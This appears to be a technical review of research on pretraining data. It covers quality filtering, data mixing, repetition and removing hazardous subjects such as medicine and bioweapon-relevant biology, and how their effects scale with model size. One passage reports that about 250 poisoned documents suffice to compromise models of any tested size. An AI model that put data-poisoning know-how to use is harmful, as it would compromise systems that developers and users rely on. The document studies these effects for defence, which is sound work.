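Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of no filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from a copy of Common Crawl that holds 240 trillion, and made five filtered versions of it:

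| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of the above and several similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
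| DCLM-Baseline | What remains of RefinedWeb after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of different sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version, varying the number of passes over the text. They wanted to know how low the loss could go on each corpus D if compute were no object:

$$L^{*}(D)=\min_{N,\,S}\;L(D,N,S)$$

N is the number of parameters and S is the number of training steps. The loss is an average over text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a corpus of machine-written text.

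In models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the raw sample eventually gave a lower loss than training on any of the five filtered versions. In a model with 15 million parameters, the loss from the raw sample stayed higher than the loss from every filtered version except DCLM-Baseline. The team trained that model on up to 100 billion tokens, about 150 passes over the sample, and saw no sign that the raw sample would ever match the other four filtered versions.

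The comparison with DCLM-Baseline looks unfair because 14 million tokens is a tiny corpus, so Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version has. The raw sample still overtook DCLM-Baseline once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough.

The raw sample was the worst of the six corpora with little compute and the best with the most compute. A developer who compares filters in short runs of GPT-2 small would probably conclude that strict filtering is better. That would be correct for a small model but could be wrong for a large model that has to repeat its data.

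### Why junk costs a small model more

A small model has to use some of its limited capacity to predict junk. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that faces k separate tasks but has room for only r of them. Beyond the unavoidable noise, its error is

$$\text{excess error}=\sum_{j=r+1}^{k}\sigma_j^2$$

where σⱼ² is the error that task j adds if the model does not learn it, with the largest first. Suppose that two useful tasks have values of 9 and 1, and a junk task has a value of 4. With room for two tasks, the model learns the first useful task and the junk, and misses the second useful task. With room for three, it learns everything and the junk does no harm.

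Adding junk data can even help a larger model. The team shuffled the words within each of a set of new web documents and added these documents to the sample. This raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model. But after about 11 billion tokens of training, it lowered the loss of the 330-million-parameter model for every amount added except the largest, which was eight times the size of the sample. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" close together, and a large enough model can learn from that.

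False text is a different matter, because no amount of capacity makes a false statement useful. Suppose that a share p of the relevant training text supports the right answer to a question, and that a filter keeps a share c of the correct text and a share w of the incorrect text. In a simplified model of how a large network answers questions, the filter improves the loss on the right answer by

$$\text{gain}=-\ln\!\left(p+(1-p)\,\frac{w}{c}\right)$$

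The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the incorrect text (w) than of the correct text (c). If it keeps 20% of the correct text and 10% of the incorrect text, the gain is 0.29 nats when half the text is correct, but only 0.025 nats when 95% is. To estimate p, the fraction of text that is correct, the team searched Common Crawl for documents relevant to questions from four MMLU subjects and had GPT-5 mini classify them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it, so p would be about 0.94. It could be much lower for conspiracy theories and contested subjects.

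### A forecast for the whole archive

A sample of 670 million tokens is a long way from 240 trillion. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and with models of up to 7 billion parameters, using only the RefinedWeb filter to save compute. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Sample size | Passes before the raw text gives a lower loss | Tokens of training |
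|---|---|---|
| 670 million | About 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | About 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | About 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times as large needs about 150 times as much training before the filter stops helping. Larger models reach that point in fewer passes over the data. An 80-million-parameter model can reach it on the smallest sample but apparently never does on the largest.

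To extend this trend to the whole archive, the team had to assume how model size and training length would grow together. They tried fixing training at 600 tokens per parameter and, separately, at four passes over the archive. The crossing point was near 10³⁰ operations under both assumptions. The paper puts the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

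The agreement between the two rules offers limited reassurance because they imply very different models. By the 6ND formula, 10³⁰ operations at 600 tokens per parameter means a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained for about 42 passes over the archive. With four passes, the same compute means a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Neither is close to any model in the experiments. The fits are almost perfectly straight lines (R² above 0.99), but they extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times as large.

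The forecast also assumes a dense transformer that samples all its text evenly throughout training. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, may be less stable on raw text. The full archive contains a higher proportion of duplicates than a small sample does. It also dates from before 2023, so the experiments provide little evidence about web pages written by AI. The paper predicts that filtering will remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck, as it is for nearly every developer today.

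For safety filters, the main limitation is that the team measured only loss on general text and scores on three easy benchmarks, not toxicity, dangerous knowledge or behaviour. A virology filter removes text because it is informative, so a higher loss on virology is the intended effect. A large model that can learn from word-shuffled pages may also learn more than a small one from the fragments that such a filter misses.

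### Do the best proportions stay the same?

The same question arises when a developer decides how much of each source to use. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for choosing these proportions. Many of them use a small proxy model to find the best proportions and apply them unchanged to the large one, which assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at both sizes.

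Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, call this assumption "rank invariance" and give strong evidence for it. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each, not counting embeddings, on random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. They then fitted a set of decision trees to predict a model's loss on web pages from the proportion of each source in its training data. The predicted ranking of 64 new mixtures nearly matched the ranking from actual models with 1 billion parameters and 25 times as much training (rank correlation 0.97, equivalent to a decision accuracy of about 92%). The 512 small runs together used about 2% of the compute of one large run.

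However, the mixtures in this test were easy to tell apart. Some were mostly web pages and others mostly quite different text, and a model trained on more web pages will predict web pages better at any size. The researchers also chose the random mixtures so that very small sources rarely took a large share, which limited how often those sources were repeated. Proxies of this size ranked mixtures much less accurately in *Olmix*.

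A high correlation across 64 mixtures doesn't mean that the best mixture stays the same. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, made an early case that it changes with the length of training. They optimised the proportions of seven sources for GPT-2 Large, once for a run of 0.3 billion tokens and once for a run of 1.2 billion. Each mixture did best at the length for which they had chosen it:

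| Mixture | Perplexity after 0.3B tokens | Perplexity after 1.2B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Best for 0.3B tokens | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Best for 1.2B tokens | 46.31 | 26.97 |

This reversal is weak evidence on its own because the two optimised mixtures differ by only about 0.004 nats at each length, half the standard deviation between seeds reported earlier for 300-million-parameter models. Both mixtures beat equal shares by about 0.04 nats.

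The reasoning behind *AutoScale* is more convincing. Suppose that source i contributes a term βᵢNᵢ^(−γᵢ) to the loss, where Nᵢ is the number of tokens from that source. A large γ means that more text from the source soon stops helping. At the best mixture, one more token from any source must reduce the loss by the same amount:

$$\beta_i\gamma_i N_i^{-(\gamma_i+1)}=\text{the same value for every source}$$

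In an invented example, an encyclopedia has γ = 1, web text has γ = 0.5, and equal shares are best for a short run. If the web text then grows 16-fold, the encyclopedia should grow only 8-fold, because 8² = 16^1.5 = 64. The total is now 12 times as large, and the encyclopedia's best share has fallen from a half to a third.

Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their fitted mixtures. Wikipedia and scientific papers took large shares in short runs, while the share of varied web text grew in longer ones. When they extrapolated from runs of up to 0.6 billion tokens to a run of 3 billion, the resulting mixture reached a perplexity of 21.1, compared with 21.7 for the mixture chosen by the RegMix method.

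That test kept the model's size fixed. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, increased the number of parameters as well. In their theory, all sources teach some basic skills, such as grammar, and each also teaches specialised skills that compete for the model's limited capacity. The loss on source i is approximately

$$L_i \approx c_i\,x_i^{-b_i} + A_i\,(D h_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

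where xᵢ is the capacity that the model devotes to the source, hᵢ is the source's share of the training text, and D is the total number of tokens. The first term covers skills that the model has no room to learn. The second covers skills that it has room for but has seen too rarely to learn well. Eᵢ is the loss that would remain anyway.

If only the first term mattered, the best training mixture would have the same proportions as the developer's test text at any scale. The second term raises the share of hard-to-learn sources above their share of the test text. Both terms shrink as training grows, but at different rates for different sources, so the best mixture changes.

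Dai and Zheng fitted this formula to models with 200 million parameters and used it to predict the best mixture of Wikipedia, GitHub, Stack Exchange and old books for a model with 700 million. The predicted mixture gave a lower loss than the one best at the smaller size. The same happened when they used seven sources and went from 122 million to 1 billion parameters. There, the predicted mixture also matched one from a competing formula fitted to many sizes, including 1 billion.

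Here too, the token count (D) rose along with the model's size (N), so the tests don't show which of the two changed the best mixture. But they suggest that a developer can adjust for scale by fitting a formula that includes N and D to the small runs, then solving it for the best mixture at the target scale.

### How often does each model read the same text?

Repetition may explain many failures to predict the best mixture. Suppose a developer wants 20% of a 10-billion-token run to come from WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens. The run needs 2 billion tokens from WikiText, so the model trains on each article about 17 times. A test run one sixteenth as long needs only 125 million, so the model trains on each article about once. Both runs use the same proportions, but the test only measures the benefit of training on the articles once and misses the diminishing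 returns from repeating them 17 times.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how badly this misleads by mixing WikiText with ordinary web text and looking for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share was 100% in a short test run of 234 million tokens but 15% in the full run of 3.74 billion tokens.

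To correct this, the developer can shrink the scarce source by the same factor as the run. If T is the length of the full run, h the source's share, n its size and S the factor, the number of passes stays the same:

$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S}=\frac{T\,h}{n}$$

In the 10-billion-token example, the developer would keep only 7.3 million tokens of WikiText for the short test, and the model would again read each article about 17 times. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, this reduced the error from 0.85 to 0.10.

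The results differ considerably between model sizes:

| Model size | Best share of WikiText in the full run | Passes over WikiText | Error of the ordinary short test | Error with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 75% | 24 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 124 million | 35% | 11 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 20% | 6 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 15% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1.17 billion | 15% | 5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

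When the team replaced WikiText with abstracts of medical papers, the results were similar.

At 30 million parameters, matching the repetition made the prediction worse. Such a small model does best with many passes over a lot of good text, and one sixteenth of WikiText is too little for it to learn from. The ordinary test looks better at this size only because its predicted best share of WikiText was between 90% and 100% at every model size, and the 30-million-parameter model happened to need the most.

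The developer can instead leave the source whole, run the test at several lengths, and extrapolate the trend in the best share to the full run. For the model the size of GPT-2 small, testing at two lengths reduced the error on WikiText from 0.65 to 0.03, compared with 0.20 for matched repetition. On the medical abstracts, testing at two lengths left an error of 0.26, so the method is less dependable than the WikiText result suggests. It also uses more tokens. For each share tested, two lengths take about 19% of the tokens of a full run and four lengths take 94%, compared with 6% for a single short test.

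Matching the repetition lets a developer predict what will happen when the same model trains for longer, but it doesn't correct for a change in model size. In the table, the best share at the same training length is 35% for the 124-million-parameter model (GPT-2 small) and 15% for the largest one. A developer who used GPT-2 small as the proxy would therefore recommend more than twice as much WikiText as the largest model should have, even with matched repetition.

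Most of these results come from a single seed, although for the ten configurations run with three seeds, the losses differed by at most 0.009 between seeds. The results also cover only the loss on the scarce source, so the best share for general ability could be different.

Repetition matters for safety interventions too, because the added documents are often scarce. Suppose a developer has 25 million tokens of stories about honest AI systems and makes them 1% of the training text, the share Tice's team used. Each story would appear once in a small run of 2.5 billion tokens, but 200 times in a run of 500 billion. To match that repetition, the small run would have to use only 125,000 tokens of stories, perhaps 125 stories. A model could easily memorise so few stories without learning anything general from them. It would be better to write more stories for the large run, or to give them a smaller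 share of it.

### A number of documents or a share of the text?

In larger models, a smaller share of added data might be enough to produce the same effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues tested how many harmful documents it takes to compromise a model. About 250 were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made its share of harmful documents more than 20 times smaller.

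If the effect of harmful text depends on the number of documents, a filter that works in a small test may fail in a large run. Suppose one document in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 99% of them. A small corpus of 2.5 million documents contains 250 harmful ones, and the filter misses two or three. A corpus of 500 million documents contains 50,000, and the filter misses 500. Only the large corpus still has more than 250 harmful documents after filtering. Text that nobody designed to do damage probably does less per document, so 250 is not a general safety limit. But the developer should estimate the number of missed documents in the full corpus as well as the percentage.

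Facts can behave in the opposite way. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into FineWeb-Edu and counted how many of the facts each model could recall. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer. The models trained on 32 billion tokens:

| Model size | Number of biographies | Share at which recall is still near zero | Share at which the model recalls many facts |
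|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 320,000 | Up to 25% | Above 30%, rising steadily |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | Up to 30% | 40% (recall of about 80%) |

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With the biographies at 20% of the text, the team trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost nothing. So for these facts, the biographies' share of the text affected what the model learned much more than the number of times each biography appeared.

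The threshold also depends on model size. When the team held the share fixed and varied the size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, recall stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to over 60%. With a larger share, smaller models could learn the facts. The team found similar thresholds for the share in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and for a simple maths skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

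Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for capacity. A model with little room stores whatever reduces its loss the most. In a simplified version of their argument, the loss on web text falls with capacity N as AN^(−α), and each unit of capacity spent on biographies reduces the loss on biographies by a fixed amount v. If biographies make up a share r of the text, learning them is worthwhile only if

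$$r\,v > (1-r)\,\alpha A\,N^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The right-hand side is what the model would gain by using the same capacity for web text. It falls as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. For small shares, the threshold is therefore roughly proportional to N^(−(α+1)). If α were 0.3, a model with ten times the capacity would have a threshold about 20 times lower. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the threshold follows a power law for both the invented biographies and real facts from Wikipedia.

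A small model might therefore learn nothing about a rare subject whether or not a filter removes it, while a larger model could learn the subject from the same share of text. An easier test or a continuous measure may not reveal the filter's effect in the small model, because the thresholds appeared in the loss on the biographies as well as in recall.

The results on harmful documents and biographies need not conflict. A few hundred documents that all teach one simple behaviour take up very little capacity, whereas a million biographies contain millions of unrelated facts. The value v in the formula also depends on how often each fact appears. Gu and colleagues found that models recalled more biographies in total when trained on only a random subset of them, at the same overall share of the data, because each remaining biography appeared more often. Rewriting the facts in a more compact form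 helped for the same reason. Developers might therefore need a fixed number of documents to teach one general habit, but should expect to need a threshold share of the data to teach many separate facts. This reading of two quite different experiments is plausible, but it needs testing for each intervention.

A direct test on GPT-2 small would cost about $210 with three seeds per arm. The developer could train the model for 2.5 billion tokens with 25 million tokens of added documents (1%), and for 10 billion tokens with either 25 million (0.25%) or 100 million (1%), along with an untreated arm at each length. The extra 75 million tokens should come from new documents, because reusing the same ones would change the amount of repetition as well as the dose. If 25 million tokens have the same effect in both the shorter and longer runs, the number of documents matters most. If the longer run needs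 100 million tokens to match the effect in the shorter one, what matters most is the documents' share of the training data.

If none of the treated arms shows an effect, the developer should try much larger shares, such as 5% and 20%, before concluding that the documents have no effect. An effect that appears only at 20% in GPT-2 small may appear at a far lower share in a larger model. Training a few models of increasing size at a fixed share would show whether the share needed to produce the effect falls with scale.

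## Does removing a subject from the data work the same way at every size?

At every size tested, from tens of millions of parameters to about 7 billion, language models trained without a subject predict text about it less well than models trained on everything. By most measures the gap widens as models grow, so small tests tend to get the direction of the effect right but underestimate its size.

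The most detailed evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained modernised GPT-2 models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and scaled the amount of text with model size. At each size they compared filters that drop whole documents with filters that act on individual tokens.

### Filtering by document and by token

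A document filter keeps or discards each document as a whole. This is crude, because a single document can cover several subjects. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. For example, one article about growing vegetables in water mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing, and a document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep the mentions of bacteria.

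A token filter judges each token in its context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Suppose that it marks three words in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch": "inserted the catheter". There are two ways to filter them:

- With **loss masking**, the model still processes the three words, but the training algorithm ignores how well it predicted them. The words remain available as context when the model predicts "before lunch".
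- With **token removal**, the software also replaces the three words with a placeholder, so the model never processes them at all.

Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medicine from using the masked words as context. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

To compare the two kinds of filter, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters of different strictness, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both kinds raised loss on medical text by the same amount, token filtering raised loss less on biology, the neighbouring subject the researchers wanted to keep.

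### Compute slowdown

It is hard to say whether a rise of 0.3 nats in medical loss is a lot. Rathi and Radford therefore convert losses into compute. They take a filtered model trained with compute C_f, measure its loss on medical text, and find the compute C_b with which an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss. The compute slowdown is

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b},\quad\text{where } L_b(C_b)=L_f(C_f)$$

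A slowdown of 10 means that the filtered model needed ten times as much training compute to get equally good at medical text.

As an invented example, suppose that medical loss is 4.0 × C^(−0.05) for the unfiltered models and 4.2 × C^(−0.03) for the filtered ones, where C is training compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. The filtered models start slightly worse and improve more slowly as compute grows.

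| Compute | Loss without filtering | Loss with filtering | Compute for an unfiltered model to match the filtered one | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.92 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.66 | 6.0 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.41 | 24 | 42 |

A developer with results for only the first two rows would see the slowdown grow 2.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, and could extrapolate to a slowdown of 42 in the last row. With only one row, the developer couldn't tell that the slowdown grows with compute.

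In the real experiment, the slowdown grew with scale for every kind of filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Token filtering beat document filtering at every size.

The figure of 7,000 is easier to grasp as a model size. When text grows in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a 7,000-fold drop in compute corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. On medical text, then, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal was about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The first of these falls below the 61-million-parameter model at the bottom of the main series, so the exact value of 7,000 depends on a thinly measured end of the curve. (The paper's list of models includes one with 13 million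 parameters, which may anchor it.)

The effect of filtering also appears to grow faster when measured by compute slowdown than by the gap in loss. In the invented example, the slowdown rises 16-fold from the first row to the last, while the gap in loss roughly triples. Even if the gap had stayed at its second-row value of 0.35, the slowdown would have risen from 6.7 to about 10.6 by the last row, because better models need more compute to reduce loss by the same amount. Anyone claiming that filtering "gets more effective with scale" should therefore specify which measure they are using.

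Rathi and Radford's medical exam questions, mentioned earlier, test the effect of filtering without relying on the loss. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of these questions, while general-knowledge scores did not noticeably drop. The team also trained the models to chat and asked them common health questions. An AI judge rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. Some answers were fluent but false, and others were circular. The document-filtered model's answers were also worse than the unfiltered model's, but by less.

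### Does the trend hold for other subjects and other models?

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, repeated the comparison between filtered and unfiltered models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. For the filtered models, they removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from the training data but kept virology. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on virology and general text. The team trained only one model of each kind at sizes of 2 billion parameters and above, and doesn't claim that the trend continues in the largest commercial systems.

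Roland and colleagues also offer what they call a speculative explanation. A small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, and it can learn that from any text. Removing the papers on nuclear physics has little effect on it, because it would have learned little nuclear physics from them. A larger model has already learned the general patterns, so more of its further progress on a subject has to come from text about that subject.

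If this is right, the gap grows because filtered models keep improving, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. All of these models trained on the same amount of data, so the growth must come from the number of parameters. In the two language-model studies, the number of parameters and the amount of training text increased together.

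The protein study also shows that a null result in small models may not hold in larger ones. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the filter made a statistically significant difference only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A team that had stopped at 150 million would have found no significant effect.

One set of results complicates the picture. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medicine out of the same web corpus as Rathi and Radford and measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. These are the increases over an unfiltered model of the same size:

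| Model size | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

(The token filter removed 15% of tokens at the first three sizes and 20% at the last, which probably explains part of the final jump. The document filter always removed 20%.)

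For the document filter, the gap on medicine hardly changed over a ninefold range of sizes. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rathi and Radford, because a constant gap in loss can mean a growing slowdown, as in the invented example. But a developer who measured loss on exam answers at 113 million parameters would have predicted the gap at 1 billion almost exactly, while one who measured compute slowdown would probably have underestimated the slowdown at 1 billion.

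### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Removing medical text from the training data can also lower a model's performance in biology, because the two subjects overlap. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

One way to check the claim that token filtering is more precise is to divide each rise on medicine in the table above by the matching rise on biology. The ratio is about 2.8 for the document filter and 3.0 for the token filter at the smallest size, and 2.9 and 3.0 at the largest. The two filters' ratios are also close at the two sizes in between. These ratios suggest that the token filter has a stronger effect on both subjects but is roughly as precise as the document filter. They don't refute the claim, because Glarou and Jaggi, unlike Rathi and Radford, did not vary the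 strictness of both filters. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine might have harmed biology far more. Still, the token filter's advantage may be smaller on exam answers than on ordinary text.

Filtering raises loss on biology text, but the increase shows no steady trend with model size. With the document filter, it was 0.49 at 113 million parameters, 0.44 at 1 billion, and lower at the sizes in between. Loss on general text changed little, falling by 0.02 or 0.03 with the document filter and rising by 0.02 to 0.06 with the token filter. A developer can therefore take side effects measured on a small model fairly seriously as an estimate for a larger one, at least for closely related subjects and within this size range.

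### What if the labels are wrong?

The experiments above had good labels, but real filters make mistakes. Even Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, they flipped labels at random and used the altered labels to train models of up to 521 million parameters. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors changed little once it was high.

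One remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes anything even slightly suspicious. This catches nearly all of the medical text but also removes a lot of harmless text. Losing that text hurts every model, but larger models learn more from what is left, so aggressive filtering looked better as models grew. Researchers who test only on a small model could easily reject a strict filter that would suit the target model.

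The effect of filtering also depends on when it starts. In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning. So a test that filters only the midtraining data is weak evidence of what filtering from the start would do.

Documents that the filter misses are a bigger problem at larger scales if a fixed number is enough to affect a model of any size, as with the 250 poisoned documents described earlier. Roland's team tested an extreme case at 800 million parameters by labelling only half of the data. The filtered models were as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training, so the filter achieved very little.

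*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tests an alternative that tolerates such errors. The method reserves a small group of parameters for the unwanted subject, lets labelled text about that subject change only those parameters, and sets them to zero after training. Unlabelled text about the subject also changes mostly the reserved parameters, so setting them to zero removes much of what the model learned from that text.

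The experiments on model size used models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. Leakage here is the amount of Spanish text that would bring an ordinary model to the treated model's level of Spanish, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the treated model's training data. In one run, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens had the same effect as 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, a leakage of 0.7%. An ordinary filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

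Leakage fell steadily as the models grew. This is encouraging, but the largest model was only eight times the size of the smallest, and half the size of GPT-2 small. Spanish is also much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues also got good results removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, but they tried this at only one size. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

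### Can a model refuse questions about a subject it never learned?

A developer who filters out a dangerous subject will usually still want the assistant to decline questions about it. Filtering might make this harder, since the model may not recognise the subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

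The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more of the other questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones, but it did better when the team trained it to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. Its failure may therefore depend partly on the form of the refusal.

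Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That is enough for refusing every question about the subject, but not for a policy that treats parts of the subject differently. In their tests, token filtering made it harder for 61-million-parameter models to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

Refusal training was done only at the largest size. A related measurement, which includes smaller models, is how well a simple classifier can tell medical tokens from others using the model's internal activity. At small sizes, the classifier did worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A test of refusals on GPT-2 small might therefore make token filtering look worse than it would at larger sizes.

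### *Deep Ignorance* at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a subject closer to the real concern and trained models nearly four times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest. Their strictest filter was the blocklist described earlier. In a gentler version, a classifier checked the midtraining documents that the blocklist caught, and those it judged harmless stayed in the data. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of midtraining documents, while the gentler version removed 4.96%. The researchers repeated a little of the filtered models' text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

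The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts chose as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in the cloze format.

The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored clearly below the unfiltered model but not as low as models treated with the best post-training methods. The team suspects that some of the remaining multiple-choice score reflects general test-taking skill. They found no apparent loss of general capability on common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or the non-biology parts of MMLU.

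The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards had withstood. But they still answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering. Adding a post-training safeguard helped with this weakness.

These results agree with the small-scale trend but don't test it. O'Brien's team trained every model at the same size, so the study doesn't show whether the filter would have done less in a smaller one, and they leave scaling trends to future work. They also removed a different subject with a different kind of filter, trained on about 80 tokens per parameter instead of about 20, and reported accuracy instead of compute slowdown. To confirm the trend, someone would have to apply the same blocklist to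 models of, say, 124 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters and measure the loss on the same cloze answers, which would take little compute by the standards of the original project.

### Does resistance to retraining grow with size?

A model that knows less about a subject may still learn it just as quickly. The evidence on retraining is more mixed than the evidence on knowledge, partly because researchers use different methods to measure how much retraining is needed.

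Rathi and Radford measured retraining as a share of the original training and found that larger filtered models need a smaller share to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models, where every size had the same amount of original training, though the retraining needed to catch up was still modest at 3 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens and found almost no trend with size. At 113 million parameters, their document-filtered models needed about 130,000 tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model, and at 1 billion they needed about 100,000.

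*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) also found no clear effect of size. Models with 20 million to 300 million parameters trained first on a corpus with one subject removed, then on the full corpus. To reach a given accuracy, they needed only about 5% as much text on that subject as a model trained on the full corpus from the start. From these results, the paper predicts a figure between 1.9% and 11.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

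The ranking of methods can also change with model size. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest models, a standard unlearning method, which edits the finished model, was slightly harder to undo by retraining than token filtering. From 224 million parameters upwards, token filtering was harder to undo, and in Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning. The difference at the smallest size could be noise, but a developer who relied on it would have chosen the method that did worse in larger models.

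The effect of Glarou and Jaggi's own method changed the most with model size. Besides filtering, they regularly trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Retraining then took 3 times as much text as with filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at 1 billion. They count this growth among their main findings, but it comes from only four model sizes and one subject.

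### Why might toxicity be different?

The success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with *Safety Pretraining* and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Both found that models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained with that text, even after safety training. Both papers explain this by arguing that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

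O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to propensities, not knowledge. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no precise information, and a model can learn what it needs from almost any text. A specific laboratory fact appears in few documents, and a model that never trained on them has little to reconstruct it from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly judges that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The distinction is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far, so a developer should not use the favourable trend for medicine to predict the effect of filtering out insults.

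### Above 7 billion parameters

The largest public matched comparisons still use models with about 7 billion parameters. Besides *Deep Ignorance*, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* reports one, which removed the programming language Rust. Before Rust returned to the training data, the filtered model correctly predicted about 52% of the terms in Rust documents, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. The filter clearly worked, but the model could still predict over half of the terms without the removed code, presumably because it had learned them from other languages and ordinary prose.

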